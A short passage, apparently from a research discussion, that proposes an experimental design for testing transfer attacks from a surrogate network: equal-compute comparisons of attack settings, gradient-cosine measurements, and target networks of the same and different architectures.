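The comparison also needs equal computation, which Wu and colleagues' design would provide by comparing 100 steps using one copy each with five steps using 20 copies each. Recording the cosine with each target's gradient would show whether success follows alignment regardless of the weights. The targets should include a second network with the surrogate's architecture, trained from a different random start. An attack that removes only the quirks of one training run should improve on that network but much less on a transformer.
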